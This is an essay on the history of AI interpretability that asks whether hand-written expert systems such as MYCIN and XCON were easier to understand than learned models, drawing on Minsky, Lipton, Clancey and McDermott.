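# Were hand-engineered AI systems ever more understandable than learned ones?

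## What it means to understand an AI system

People can build an artificial intelligence (AI) system by writing down its behaviour as rules, formulas and facts, or by collecting examples and letting a training procedure adjust numbers until the outputs fit. From about the 1950s to the 1980s, most researchers used the first approach, known as symbolic AI. The deep neural networks behind current AI products are built by training. A common view is that developers could understand the symbolic systems they wrote but cannot understand the networks they train. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer, 2020) gives a typical version of this view. It argues that some symbolic systems came close to the ideal of an explainable system because they used representations that people could read, whereas a deep network stores what it has learned in weights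 that people cannot read.

The view that hand-engineered AI systems were more understandable than learned ones is hard to test as stated. "Understand" covers several abilities, and a person can have some without the others. The hand-written systems people remember were also mostly far smaller than the learned systems they use now.

### The received claim

In *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrate this view with an imagined bank that uses a machine-learning program to approve mortgages. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that the program is not given applicants' race. Yet approvals of black applicants have been falling, and when given ten genuine applications that human judges consider equally strong, the program accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.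 If the program is a complicated neural network (layers of simple units with adjustable weights between them), it may be nearly impossible to find out why, or even how, it does this. If it is a decision tree (a branching series of tests) or a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them), an auditor may discover that the program uses address information, which can stand in for race.

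The auditor in this story learns a lot from reading the tree. It leads to a particular test with a name that a person recognises, and the bank can remove that test. The argument is even stronger for hand-written systems. A person wrote every rule in terms that specialists already used, so each rule had a meaning before the program ran, and the program only applies the rules. Anyone who doubts a decision can therefore trace it to a rule, judge that rule on its merits and correct it.

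The bank's decision tree in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example is also a learned program, because a training procedure picked its tests. The example therefore compares two forms of learned program, and citing it in favour of hand-written code requires an additional premise.

Other writers do class rules as transparent. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, quotes specialists who describe rule systems, decision trees and linear models as easy to interpret but usually limited in predictive power. It adds that people distrust neural networks in safety applications because it isn't feasible to prove that they perform well on every possible input. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) puts the contrast most strongly, saying that a person can always simulate a decision tree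 but never a neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) is more careful and treats it as a convention to class trees as transparent and deep learning as opaque.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky concede that, to create a superhuman chess player, the programmers of Deep Blue had to give up their ability to predict its particular moves. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was mostly hand-engineered.

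### Early doubts about ordinary programs

Long before deep learning, people doubted that programmers understood their own programs. In *Why Programming Is a Good Medium*, Minsky (1967), a founder of AI research at MIT, attacked the belief that a computer can do only what someone has precisely told it to do. One of his examples came from a question-answering program by Bertram Raphael, which had to determine whether "has" meant "owns" or "has as a part". The program looked up the thing possessed. If its stored information listed that thing only as a part of something, it chose "has as a part"; if only as property, it chose "owns". If both were listed, it applied a finer test to the possessor, and if that failed, it prompted the user to rephrase.

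After the program had learned that a chain is part of a bicycle, it interpreted "the power-saw has a chain" to mean that the chain is part of the saw. The user then typed in that John owns a chain. Because of this added fact, the program could not interpret a later sentence saying that a cuckoo clock has a chain, and it prompted the user to rephrase it.

Anyone can check that result by hand, because the procedure has only a few steps. Minsky's argument is about large programs with many such procedures. He compared each procedure to a small court that the program consults when it meets an ambiguity. He thought that once a large program has many courts that can call on one another, its author has only a sketchy idea of when each will be used.

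Repairs make a program harder to understand. Warren Teitelman was writing a program for the puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals cross a river in a small boat, and its moves kept leading to positions where the cannibals ate the missionaries. He typed in a line of advice that made the program's measure of progress reject those positions. He could do this without knowing much about how the measure worked or what earlier advice already affected it. But another change might cause the program to skip the measure in certain positions, and the same failure would return. The programmer could then study the whole program or add another patch. Minsky wrote that after enough patches, the programmer "can no longer predict what will happen", and that when several people patch the same program, none of them understands it all.

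Minsky wrote that some big programs had already reached this state, but he named none and reported no measurements. He was not complaining, since his essay celebrates programming as a medium for vague ideas. Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, drew a darker conclusion in "Incomprehensible Programs", a chapter of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He argued that teams build large systems over many years, and that by the time an organisation depends on one, most of the original programmers have left and nobody understands its inner workings. He was troubled by the loss of responsibility, and *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), by his student Ronni Rosenberg, quotes his 1972 warning that no human being is any longer responsible for what the machine says. Rosenberg adds that the incomprehensible systems are often those with no well-formed theory behind them.

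### Rules, features and fitted weights

An expert system applies knowledge that its builders have collected from human specialists and written down as explicit rules or facts. These make up its knowledge base. A separate program, the inference engine, chooses which rules to apply and in what order. The usual form is the production rule, an IF-THEN statement that acts when its conditions match the facts the program currently holds. Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, show the mechanism with two rules over meaningless symbols, here slightly simplified:

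- Rule 1: IF memory contains DD and an expression beginning with EE, THEN add BB.
- Rule 2: IF memory contains XX, THEN add CC and DD.

At the start, memory contains XX and the expression (EE FF), but no DD. The engine tries the rules in order. Rule 1 fails because DD is missing. Rule 2 matches, so the engine adds CC and DD and goes back to the top. Now both conditions of Rule 1 hold, so the engine adds BB. When several rules match at once, the engine needs a policy for choosing among them, such as taking the first in the list or the one that mentions the newest fact.

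Rule 1 could not act until Rule 2 had, although neither rule mentions the other. Davis and King trace both the appeal and the difficulty of rule systems to this indirectness. Because no rule calls another, an author can add or delete one without rewriting the rest. They call a program highly modular if such a change has no unanticipated effect on other parts. But the same indirectness makes it hard to tell from the rules how the whole system will behave. Their example is adding two single-digit numbers. An ordinary procedure does it in five plain lines. The rule version takes five rules and some odd marker symbols, one of which serves only to keep an early rule from acting twice. The rule version also stores its answers for reuse, so the two are not exactly equivalent. In some systems the order of the rules also matters a great deal. In a family of programs that simulated human memory, swapping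 two rules produced very different behaviour. Davis had helped to build rule-based systems, which gives these admissions some weight.

A feature is a measured property of the input that a system uses to make its decision. In a feature-engineered pipeline, people design the features and the intermediate outputs of a chain of stages, and often let a fitting procedure set some of the weights. The credit scores of the American company FICO work in roughly this way, as described in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). The features include the average age of an applicant's accounts, the debt ratio and the number of late payments. The weights come from logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, and FICO gave interpretability as a reason for choosing this method.

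A learned model is one whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers fitted to data, whether it is a decision tree with five tests or a network with billions of weights. The distinction between learned and hand-engineered systems is not sharp. *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) discusses Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which scored positions with a formula whose terms stood for configurations of pieces and squares. The program chose the terms from a ready-made list and learned their weights by playing many games, some of them against itself.

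### Four questions

Tracing means following the steps that led to a single decision. For example, if a loan program refuses someone, a clerk who can list the tests the application failed has traced that decision.

Predicting a change means saying beforehand what else will change when someone edits one part of the system, such as which other applicants will get a different answer if the bank deletes the address. Even with a short formula, this can be hard to predict. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy or a weakened immune system.

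Justification is the reason a rule, feature or weight is right, as distinct from the fact that the system used it. Minsky prints a short program for square roots, attributed to Newton. It takes a guess R for the root of X, replaces it with the average of R and X/R, and repeats until R² is within 0.001 of X. A schoolchild could trace these steps, but showing why they work takes some algebra. If the guess R is too high by *e*, the next is too high by *e*²/2R, which is less than half of *e*. In other cases, a system uses a feature because of an accident of the data. Lipton describes a model of pneumonia deaths that rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The rating matched the records because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, but it was backwards as a guide to who needs treatment. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, could cite the rules behind its advice but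 not the reasons for those rules. Moor counted such citations as justifications, but they are traces by the definition used here.

Label grounding concerns whether a named part of a system tracks what its name suggests in the world. A feature named "debt ratio" can fail to track how financially stretched a borrower is. Lipton points out that borrowers can improve their ratio by asking for larger credit lines and spending no more than before, which doesn't change their ability to repay.

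Two existing vocabularies overlap with these questions. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. He calls it decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. His third term, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. Lipton introduced these terms because of confusion about what interpretability meant, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by them and still describes interpretability as ill-defined.

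Simulatability resembles tracing, but Lipton notes that it could mean either following one case through a model or grasping the whole model. A decision tree that makes twenty tests before each answer can have more than a million end points. A person can follow one application through it in a minute but can't survey the whole tree, which may be necessary to predict the effect of a change. Decomposability is similar to label grounding but less demanding, because it requires only an intuitive explanation, which can be false.

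In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency: functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion with particular data and hardware. Run transparency helps people trace what a program did, and structural transparency helps them predict the effect of a change. Functional transparency matters for justification, because a proof about Newton's method helps justify a result only if the program really carries out Newton's method.

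Creel argues that a program can have any of the three without the others. Someone with the weights and an image could trace the thousands of responses inside a smallish neural network to its answer and still not know why it classifies images correctly. Hand-written programs can also lack one of the three. Climate scientists join many sub-models and make them fit with local fixes that have no theoretical motivation, so a tidy description of the algorithm may no longer be true of the code.

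### What a fair comparison needs

Comparisons of hand-written and learned systems often overlook differences in size. Lipton denies that rule systems, linear models or decision trees are interpretable in themselves, because an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Belady and Lehman, who studied how large programs evolve, argued that any program varied enough to count as large is essentially beyond one person's grasp. Comparing a fifty-rule expert system with a billion-weight network therefore reveals little about whether writing a system by hand makes it easier to understand. Whether a hand-written system of equal size and ability would be easier to read is disputed, and some AI safety proposals depend on the answer.

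Secrecy is also different from being hard to understand. A lender can hide a ten-line scoring formula that any clerk could follow, while nobody may be able to explain a network even after a laboratory publishes all its weights. Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, criticise the habit of equating seeing a system with knowing how it works. Creel describes two standard cosmology software packages that were available for inspection but contained coding errors that scientists discovered only when they compared the packages' results.

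A comparison meant to isolate the effect of hand-writing should hold the task fixed and keep performance similar, because otherwise one system may be more readable because it does less. Closing the performance gap can itself make a system less readable. In Lipton's own work on clinical records, linear models approached the accuracy of neural networks only with heavily engineered features, which made the linear models less decomposable.

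A claim that a system is understandable should also name the observer. Rosenberg argues that incomprehensibility, unlike the colour of an orange, depends on who is looking and what they want to do. An airline reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who try to modify it. At least four observers matter: the builder, the maintainer who inherits the system, the user who acts on its output, and the investigator who arrives after something has gone wrong. The auditor in the mortgage example is an investigator trying to explain a pattern of refusals, while Minsky's programmer is a maintainer about to make a change. One may succeed and the other fail with the same program.

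## MYCIN: rules that could be cited but not justified

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on which antibiotics to give patients with serious infections. *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) describes its task as choosing drugs for bacteremia, the presence of bacteria in the blood. The team later added rules for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. After four years of work with physicians, MYCIN had about 450 rules and several hundred facts in tables, according to *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* by William Clancey, a member of the team.

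MYCIN should be one of the easier hand-written systems to understand, because explanation was one of its designers' aims. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan chose a simple, uniform rule format that they expected to be easy to modify. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that both experts and non-experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. Doctors seem to have agreed. In a later survey of 200 physicians, mentioned in *Explanation as a Topic*, good explanations were the most important requirement for a clinical advice program.

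### How the program explained itself

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, a method usually called backward chaining. Its top-level rule set three conditions for recommending a therapy. The program had to gather information about the patient's cultures and current treatment, determine which organisms in the cultures needed treating, and consider any other organisms that the circumstances suggested. To meet the third condition, the inference engine tried, one by one, every rule that could conclude something about those other organisms. Each condition of each rule became a goal in turn, with its own set of rules. When the program reached a fact that only the doctor could supply, it asked for it.

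The doctor could respond to any question by typing WHY. The program then printed the rule that needed the answer and the goal that rule served. Typing WHY again moved one step up the chain of rules, towards the original goal. After the consultation, the doctor could ask HOW the program had reached a conclusion, and it printed the rules and answers it had used.

Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, demonstrates these commands with a rule about steroids, number 543. In slightly simplified form it runs:

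- IF the infection that needs treatment is meningitis,
- and there is only circumstantial evidence about the organism,
- and the meningitis is bacterial,
- and the patient is taking corticosteroids,
- THEN the cause may be *E. coli* (.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (.1).

In the sample consultation, question 23 was whether a patient named J. Smith was a compromised host, meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor typed WHY three times. The program first printed rule 343, under which a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. It then printed rule 395, under which a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids. Finally, it printed rule 543 and noted that the first three conditions already held. The doctor then answered no to question 23, and rule 543 failed on its fourth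 condition, which concerned corticosteroids.

Afterwards the doctor asked whether the program had considered steroids, and it cited the failed condition. When the doctor asked how it had concluded that the patient was not taking steroids, it cited rule 395 and question 23.

MYCIN therefore does well on tracing. Its trace was also faithful, because it printed the rules the engine had used, whereas a language model's written reasoning may not match the computation behind its answer. The main difficulty was the trace's length. According to Clancey, about 20% of the rules typically contributed to the conclusions in a case, which would be around 90 rules, and hundreds of others failed to apply. A user who wanted to see every line of reasoning had to ask very many questions.

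The program could not tell the doctor why steroids pointed to *E. coli*. The medical reason is that steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. None of this was in the knowledge base, which did not even contain the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium. A fourth WHY would have taken the doctor further up the chain, to the rule about choosing a therapy, without explaining the immunology. Randall Davis, who wrote the explanation facility, had already acknowledged that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer WHY in any other sense.

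The weights were also hard to interpret, a failure of label grounding in numbers that people chose by hand. MYCIN's builders called them certainty factors, and a factor of 1.0 meant that a conclusion was definite. But Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the factors in rules like the one for *E. coli* generally mixed likelihood with costs and benefits, including how important it was to consider an organism when choosing treatment. An organism could get a higher number because it was common or because it was dangerous to miss. A reader therefore can't assume that the .4 for *E. coli* measures only how likely it is, because the rule doesn't separate the two.

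### What happened when students had to learn the rules

MYCIN had performed well in several formal evaluations, so Clancey tried to use its rules to teach medical students. His tutoring program, GUIDON, gave the student a case to work through as the consultant. The student asked for information and proposed organisms, and GUIDON compared these choices with MYCIN's on the same case. Clancey expected to simply reuse MYCIN's explanation facility, and he was completely surprised by how little it could do for a student.

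In one GUIDON session, a student asks why it matters that a patient has burns. GUIDON answers that this fact will lead to the conclusion that *Pseudomonas* may be present, and cites rule 578. This answer is another trace, and to offer more, the team had to attach new material to the rule. A physician wrote a paragraph explaining that the surface of a severe burn is sterile for a short time, that gram-negative bacteria (a large class that includes *Pseudomonas*) dominate it by the third day, and that they have invaded the tissue below by the fifth. The team also recorded the rule's author, the date of its last change and a journal article. This material properly justifies the rule, but the engine did not use it to reach any conclusion, so MYCIN would still have run if someone had changed the rule without updating the paragraph.

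Clancey had met the same problem as a newcomer. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls joining the project in January 1975 and writing an essay that April about why one short rule was so hard to understand: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." He knew what all the words meant but not why the rule was correct. It is correct because tetracycline accumulates in developing bones through chelation and can blacken a child's permanent teeth.

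A doctor who knows this also knows when to break the rule. The infection might kill the child, so the doctor should sometimes prescribe tetracycline and accept the damage to the teeth. MYCIN could not reason in this way. Its rules also could not explain an outbreak in the San Francisco Bay Area of a form of meningitis from the San Joaquin Valley. Unusual winds had carried the organisms to the Bay Area, so people caught the disease without travelling to the valley. A human expert could explain this using general knowledge of how people catch infections.

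Experts knew the reasons for some of MYCIN's rules but left them out. Wallis and Shortliffe give the example of the rule for giving the drug carbenicillin together with an aminoglycoside, which omits the fact that the two work better in combination against serious *Pseudomonas* infections. They say that experts know such mechanisms, and that the rules leave them out for efficiency. But when Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often could not. Other physicians answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they consciously used. An expert can therefore write a correct rule from experience without being able to say why it is correct. This undermines the usual praise of hand-written systems, because people who offer it assume that a rule's author must have understood it.

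A satisfying explanation may be false. Medical students long learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis. Biologists have discredited that explanation, though it still works as a memory aid.

### Order as a hidden instruction

A student also needs to learn how to approach a case, and here MYCIN's rules were misleading. The order of a rule's conditions often mattered, although they looked like an unordered list. Rule 535, which links alcoholism to certain organisms, first requires the patient to be over 17, so that the program would not ask whether a small child was an alcoholic. Nothing in the rule distinguished this condition from the medical evidence. Swapping the two conditions would have left the logic unchanged but made the program ask that question about children.

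The first three conditions of the steroids rule, which also appeared in about 40 other rules, including the alcoholism rule, had a similar purpose. They made the program establish that the patient had meningitis, and then that it was bacterial, before it considered particular bacteria. Clancey inferred this plan from diagrams he drew of how the rules called on one another. The program moved from general to specific diagnoses, as a teacher might recommend, but no rule contained that advice.

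Some rules existed mainly to control others. The top-level rule about therapy was really a procedure with steps in a fixed order. Another rule applied only if all the ordinary rules had failed to establish whether an organism needed oxygen. It suggested slow-growing organisms, because these might not yet have shown up in a culture. When nothing has appeared, it is sensible to consider causes that would not be visible yet. But the rule contained only this one instance of that general principle, in the same format as a rule about symptoms.

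In other places the order was arbitrary. When several rules bore on the same goal, MYCIN tried them in numeric order, which was just the order in which people had typed them in. The program considered alcoholism before steroids because rule 535 came before rule 543, and there was no other reason to give a student who asked why. In one consultation that Clancey prints, the questions about alcoholism and removal of the spleen both concern the same organism, pneumococcus, but three other questions come between them. A student who took this sequence as a model of how a doctor thinks would have been misled.

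These habits made the effects of changes hard to predict, at least for newcomers. *NEOMYCIN* (Clancey and Letsinger, 1981) describes 40 pairs of rules in which one rule used circumstantial evidence and the other gave the same evidence less weight when laboratory evidence was also available. The general principle appeared nowhere, so anyone who wanted to revise it would have had to find all the pairs. Another rule used a table with five ranges to convert the protein level in the spinal fluid into weights for four kinds of meningitis. The table was based on the expert's simple idea that low protein suggested a virus and high protein suggested bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis. Clancey doubted that a physician new to MYCIN could safely change the table without first learning why it was correct.

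The meanings of labels also drifted. The team's term "significance" came to cover both evidence that the patient had an infection and evidence that a culture was free of contamination. Rule authors could keep using the vague term because the program still gave correct advice.

Clancey concluded that people other than the original authors found MYCIN's rules difficult to modify. He based this on experience with the project rather than a controlled test, so it is hard to say how often a newcomer's change would have gone wrong. Still, MYCIN had about 450 rules and its builders had designed it to be easy to change, and the problem could only get worse in much larger rule bases such as XCON's.

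### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey's remedy was to separate three kinds of knowledge that MYCIN's authors had either packed into the rules or left out. For the steroids rule they look like this:

| Kind of knowledge | What it covers | In the case of steroids |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | The plan for ordering goals and hypotheses | Look for factors that widen the range of possible causes |
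| Structure | The categories that connect the plan to medical facts | Steroids are a medication that compromises the patient's defences, and compromised defences suggest unusual causes |
| Support | The reason why the rule is right | Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria already in the body can cause an infection |

Clancey and Reed Letsinger built NEOMYCIN by reorganising and extending MYCIN along these lines. It had an explicit tree of diseases, separate rules for facts such as the link between age and alcoholism, and meta-rules, which are rules about how to use other rules. The meta-rules mentioned no particular disease. For example, when two diagnoses under consideration differed in some feature, such as how long the illness lasts or how far it spreads, one meta-rule made the program ask a question that would separate them.

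Clancey and Letsinger illustrate this meta-rule with a simple case, a four-year-old boy with double vision. At one point the program's hypotheses included both chronic meningitis and a brain abscess. Both are long-lasting infections of the central nervous system, but an abscess is confined to one place, so the program asked whether the boy had neurological signs that pointed to a single location. A student who wondered why this question came next could now read the reason in a rule and apply that rule to other diseases. Later work used these rules to state the strategy in explanations.

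Defenders of hand-written systems can fairly reply that, although MYCIN's rules hid a lot, people could read them, notice patterns such as the 40 rules with the same three opening conditions, and rewrite the system more clearly as NEOMYCIN. In preliminary runs, NEOMYCIN gave results comparable to MYCIN's and asked fewer questions. Clancey and Letsinger don't report testing whether students or maintainers understood it better, but its design clearly makes the strategy easier to understand.

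The rewrite took a lot of work, though. Clancey couldn't recover the rules' purpose from the rules alone, and needed many hours with their original authors to work it out. A team whose authors had left might not have managed it. The new format also required experts to classify their knowledge as well as supply it. NEOMYCIN needed many facts that MYCIN had never contained, partly because its builders wanted it to consider diseases other than infections.

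Some of the unexplained ordering also moved from the rules into the meta-rules. One group of meta-rules made the program check neighbouring diseases before more specific ones, but the program contained no reason for this order. Another group was ordered arbitrarily because Clancey had no theory for choosing among its meta-rules. Support knowledge improved least. Clancey and Letsinger recorded justifications for some of NEOMYCIN's rules, but when Clancey compared six AI systems, including NEOMYCIN, he found none that used such justifications while solving a problem.

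Making the reasons behind a rule explicit can even make a program less robust. Clancey gives the example of a NEOMYCIN meta-rule to ask a general question before a specific one. A doctor might do this because time is short and the specific finding is rare. If the builders replace the simple rule with these conditions, they must add data on how common each finding is, and the program must check whether the doctor is in a hurry. The program will also stop asking the general question in other situations where it might have helped. Clancey thought MYCIN's crude, uniform format was perhaps the reason for its success, since the team could add knowledge easily and test it quickly.

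### Clancey's second thoughts

By 1993 Clancey doubted the goal as well as the method. As a newcomer he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He writes that a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know". He had once regarded a justification as an objective record of why a rule is correct, but now preferred to call it a design rationale, an account of what was wrong with the previous version given how people had used it. He also decided that the drift in terms like "significance" was a normal part of how people change their representations, and that a better notation would not prevent it.

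Because of this, he came to think that students should learn more than a taxonomy of diseases. They should also learn why doctors classify diseases at all, what the categories leave out and how experts settle disagreements about them. If he could start again, he would give students the original MYCIN, challenge them to find new clinical cases that it got wrong, and have them explain why it had failed.

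Engineers sometimes use the term "glass box" for a system whose workings are open to view. Clancey concluded, citing a 1990 dissertation by Etienne Wenger, that "glass box design" is a relation between the design and the practices of a community, not a property of the system alone. The contents of the rules still matter, because MYCIN lacked the reason for the tetracycline rule no matter who was reading it. But a doctor who already knows what the drug does to children's teeth can see from the rule when to break it, which Clancey could not do when he read it in 1975.

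## XCON: ten years of maintaining a large rule base

XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to plan the assembly of its computers, had 6,200 rules by 1987, while MYCIN had about 450, maintained by a team of researchers. DEC's staff changed XCON while the company's factories depended on it, so its history shows how well people could predict the effect of editing one rule among thousands.

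John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie-Mellon University, began work on XCON in December 1978. He called it R1, and XCON was DEC's name for it. DEC let customers pick their own components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. For each order, someone had to check that the parts would work together, add any that were missing and decide where everything went. McDermott writes in *The Formative Years* that DEC had tried several times to automate this with ordinary programs and failed.

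### How one rule can silence another

At first R1 configured only one model, the VAX-11/780. About 420 components were available for it, and McDermott (1980) estimates in *R1* that a configurer had to know eight properties of each, such as its voltage. The constraints on combining them had many exceptions. One type of box held five small backplanes (the frames that circuit boards plug into). A large backplane could usually replace two small ones, but not the second and third, because all the boards in a backplane had to draw power from the same regulator, and one regulator powered the first two positions while another powered the rest.

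McDermott wrote R1 in OPS4, a language for production rules, and later rewrote it in OPS5. An OPS program keeps its current facts in a working memory and applies one matching rule at a time, as in Davis and King's two-rule example. R1 worked forwards from the customer's order, unlike MYCIN, which worked backwards from a goal. Across 20 sample orders, R1 applied rules an average of 1,056 times per order.

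Each rule belonged to a subtask, which McDermott called a context, and could act only while that context was the current one. In April 1980 R1 had 84 contexts for configuring an order, with about eight rules in each. Several of the eight often matched at once, and OPS4 then favoured the more specific rule. Two rules for assigning power supplies, slightly simplified, show the effect:

- Rule 2: IF a cabinet contains a module of any type, there is space for that module's power supply, and a power supply is available, THEN put the power supply in the space.
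- Rule 7: IF a cabinet contains a unibus adaptor, there is space for its power supply, and both a power supply and an H7101 regulator are available, THEN put the power supply and the regulator in the space.

A unibus adaptor is one type of module, so both rules match when a regulator is available. Rule 7 matches everything rule 2 matches plus the regulator, so OPS4 applies rule 7. Rule 7 fills the space, and rule 2 never acts on that adaptor.

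Rule 7 changes what rule 2 does without changing its text. McDermott wanted this effect, because DEC's experts described their work as doing one thing unless some special circumstance applied. But a maintainer who doesn't know about rule 7 will think that rule 2 handles every type of module.

The same preference for more specific rules determined when a subtask ended. Each context had a rule that ended it, whose only condition was that the context was active. Because this was the most general rule in the context, it acted only after the others had finished. In MYCIN, the order of a rule's conditions contained hidden instructions about sequence. In R1, the sequence depended partly on how specific each rule was, so a maintainer who added a condition to a rule could also raise its priority.

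### Finding and explaining mistakes

R1 was easy to trace for someone who knew OPS4. For an order with 142 components, McDermott prints a record of the step at which R1 entered each subtask. When an expert objected to part of a configuration, the subtask at fault was usually obvious, and McDermott had only a handful of rules to search. Other people needed someone to translate the rules, because an OPS4 rule looked little like its English equivalent.

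DEC tested R1 in October and November 1979. Six experts checked its configurations of the 50 most recent orders, spending eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in finer detail than the human configurers worked out. The team corrected R1 after each batch of ten orders, so the later orders were run on a better program.

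By April 1980 R1 had configured over 300 more orders, and experts had rejected nine of the results. DEC expected it to get at least 90% of orders right. From May to December, however, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. An engineer examined the reports and found that the causes fell fairly evenly into five classes:

- a wrong description of a component in R1's database
- wrong configuration knowledge
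- missing configuration knowledge
- an error in the data that someone had entered
- a misunderstanding by the person who filed the report

Neither the misunderstandings nor the data-entry errors were faults in R1. If each class made up a fifth of the reports, wrong or missing configuration knowledge affected about 16% of orders and wrong component descriptions another 8%. McDermott said these faults occurred because R1 had so far processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

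The wrong component descriptions were failures of label grounding. A correct rule about voltage can still produce a bad configuration if the voltage recorded for a part is wrong. Cable lengths went wrong for a different reason. The early R1 had no information about the customer's room, so it laid out all the equipment in a straight line and based its "estimated length required" for some cables on that layout. In McDermott's printed example, R1 assigned a three-foot cable to a gap it had estimated at 25.3 feet.

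R1's rules also left out reasons. One rule marks any memory controller beyond the second as unsupported and sends the salesperson a note that a system can have only two, without explaining why. DEC's engineers could probably explain such limits better than MYCIN's physicians could justify their rules, because DEC had designed the machines. But some constraints have no engineering reason. In *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues describe a similar program for telephone equipment at AT&T, where the marketing department had imposed some of the constraints.

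### From 250 rules to 6,200

The April 1979 prototype had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed that it contained half the knowledge it needed, but by September R1 had about 750 rules, because special situations had required twice as many rules as the basic task.

Experts could not list these exceptions on request. They assured McDermott they had told him everything relevant, then looked at R1's output and asked how it could have done that. The condition they had left out usually seemed obvious once they explained it. McDermott often copied the faulty rule and added the missing condition, so the copy would override the original in the special case. Ripple-down rules, a later method, attach each exception to the rule it corrects.

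In 1980 McDermott and three colleagues rewrote R1 in OPS5 and reduced it to about 500 rules. They dropped 100 rules that tested whether R1 had reached a goal and 50 that fetched data. They eliminated about 150 more by removing redundancy, finding generalisations and simplifying strategies, and added about 50 new ones. By December R1 had grown again, to about 850 rules, mostly because of new capabilities.

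Polit's *R1 And Beyond* gives two later counts from inside DEC, about 1,000 rules when the company's own staff took over maintenance and 2,500 by the time the article appeared in 1985. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year.

| Date | Rules (approximate) | Possible pairs of rules |
|---|---|---|
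| April 1979 | 250 | 31,125 |
| September 1979 | 750 | 280,875 |
| After the 1980 rewrite | 500 | 124,750 |
| December 1980 | 850 | 360,825 |
| By 1985 | 2,500 | 3,123,750 |
| 1987 | 6,200 | 19,216,900 |

The last column gives the number of different pairs among *n* rules, *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Between September 1979 and 1987, the number of rules grew about eightfold and the number of pairs about 68-fold. Most pairs of rules probably never affected each other, so the number of pairs is only an upper limit on pairwise interactions.

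Contexts limited how many pairs of rules could compete. In April 1980 R1 had 666 rules for configuring orders, spread over the 84 contexts. If every context had eight rules, each would contain 28 pairs that could compete, for a total of about 2,350, or roughly 1% of the 221,445 possible pairs. With contexts of the same size, the number of competing pairs would grow only in proportion to the number of rules, reaching about 21,700 at 6,200 rules.

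Rules in different contexts can still affect one another, because one rule may leave facts in working memory that another matches much later. McDermott asked only how many different rules could act immediately after a given rule. The contexts set an upper limit of eight on the average, and the 20 sample orders suggested a lower limit of about two. He called an exact answer "more or less impossible", because each rule helped to satisfy the conditions of many others and someone would have to trace every possible order. About a third of the rules never acted in those 20 orders, so rerunning the orders after an edit would not have shown a maintainer whether those rules still worked.

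McDermott reports that when R1 had fewer than 800 rules, changing a rule rarely had bad side effects, and these usually stayed within that rule's context. Kingston (1987), in *Rule-Based Expert Systems and Beyond*, agrees that people can add rules to a small system without worrying much about the others. But he warns that in larger systems, especially those that work forwards as R1 did, a new rule can have unexpected effects throughout the program. Engineers who build machine-learning pipelines call a similar problem entanglement.

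### Easy to extend and hard to read

McDermott drew two seemingly conflicting conclusions from R1's early years. One was that adding knowledge piece by piece tends to make a knowledge base convoluted and "less intelligible" to its maintainers. His evidence was the rewrite, which had exposed duplicated knowledge, groups of rules that a single general rule could replace, and complicated ways of doing easy things. He thought R1 would probably need more than one rewrite.

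McDermott also concluded that R1 could take on large new capabilities with almost no change to its existing rules. For example, a factory manager asked for a change in how R1 handled incomplete orders. R1 automatically added the missing parts, as DEC had originally wanted, but about 20% of orders were incomplete, and the factory preferred to assemble what it could and ask the customer about the rest. McDermott and two DEC employees made R1 configure each incomplete order a second time, leaving out any component that lacked a prerequisite. This took about 50 new rules and less than one person-month.

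The factory then asked for a way to follow special instructions from customers who ordered many nearly identical systems. The researchers at Carnegie-Mellon added about 100 rules that detected when an instruction applied and changed the working memory to satisfy it. The ordinary rules then ran as before.

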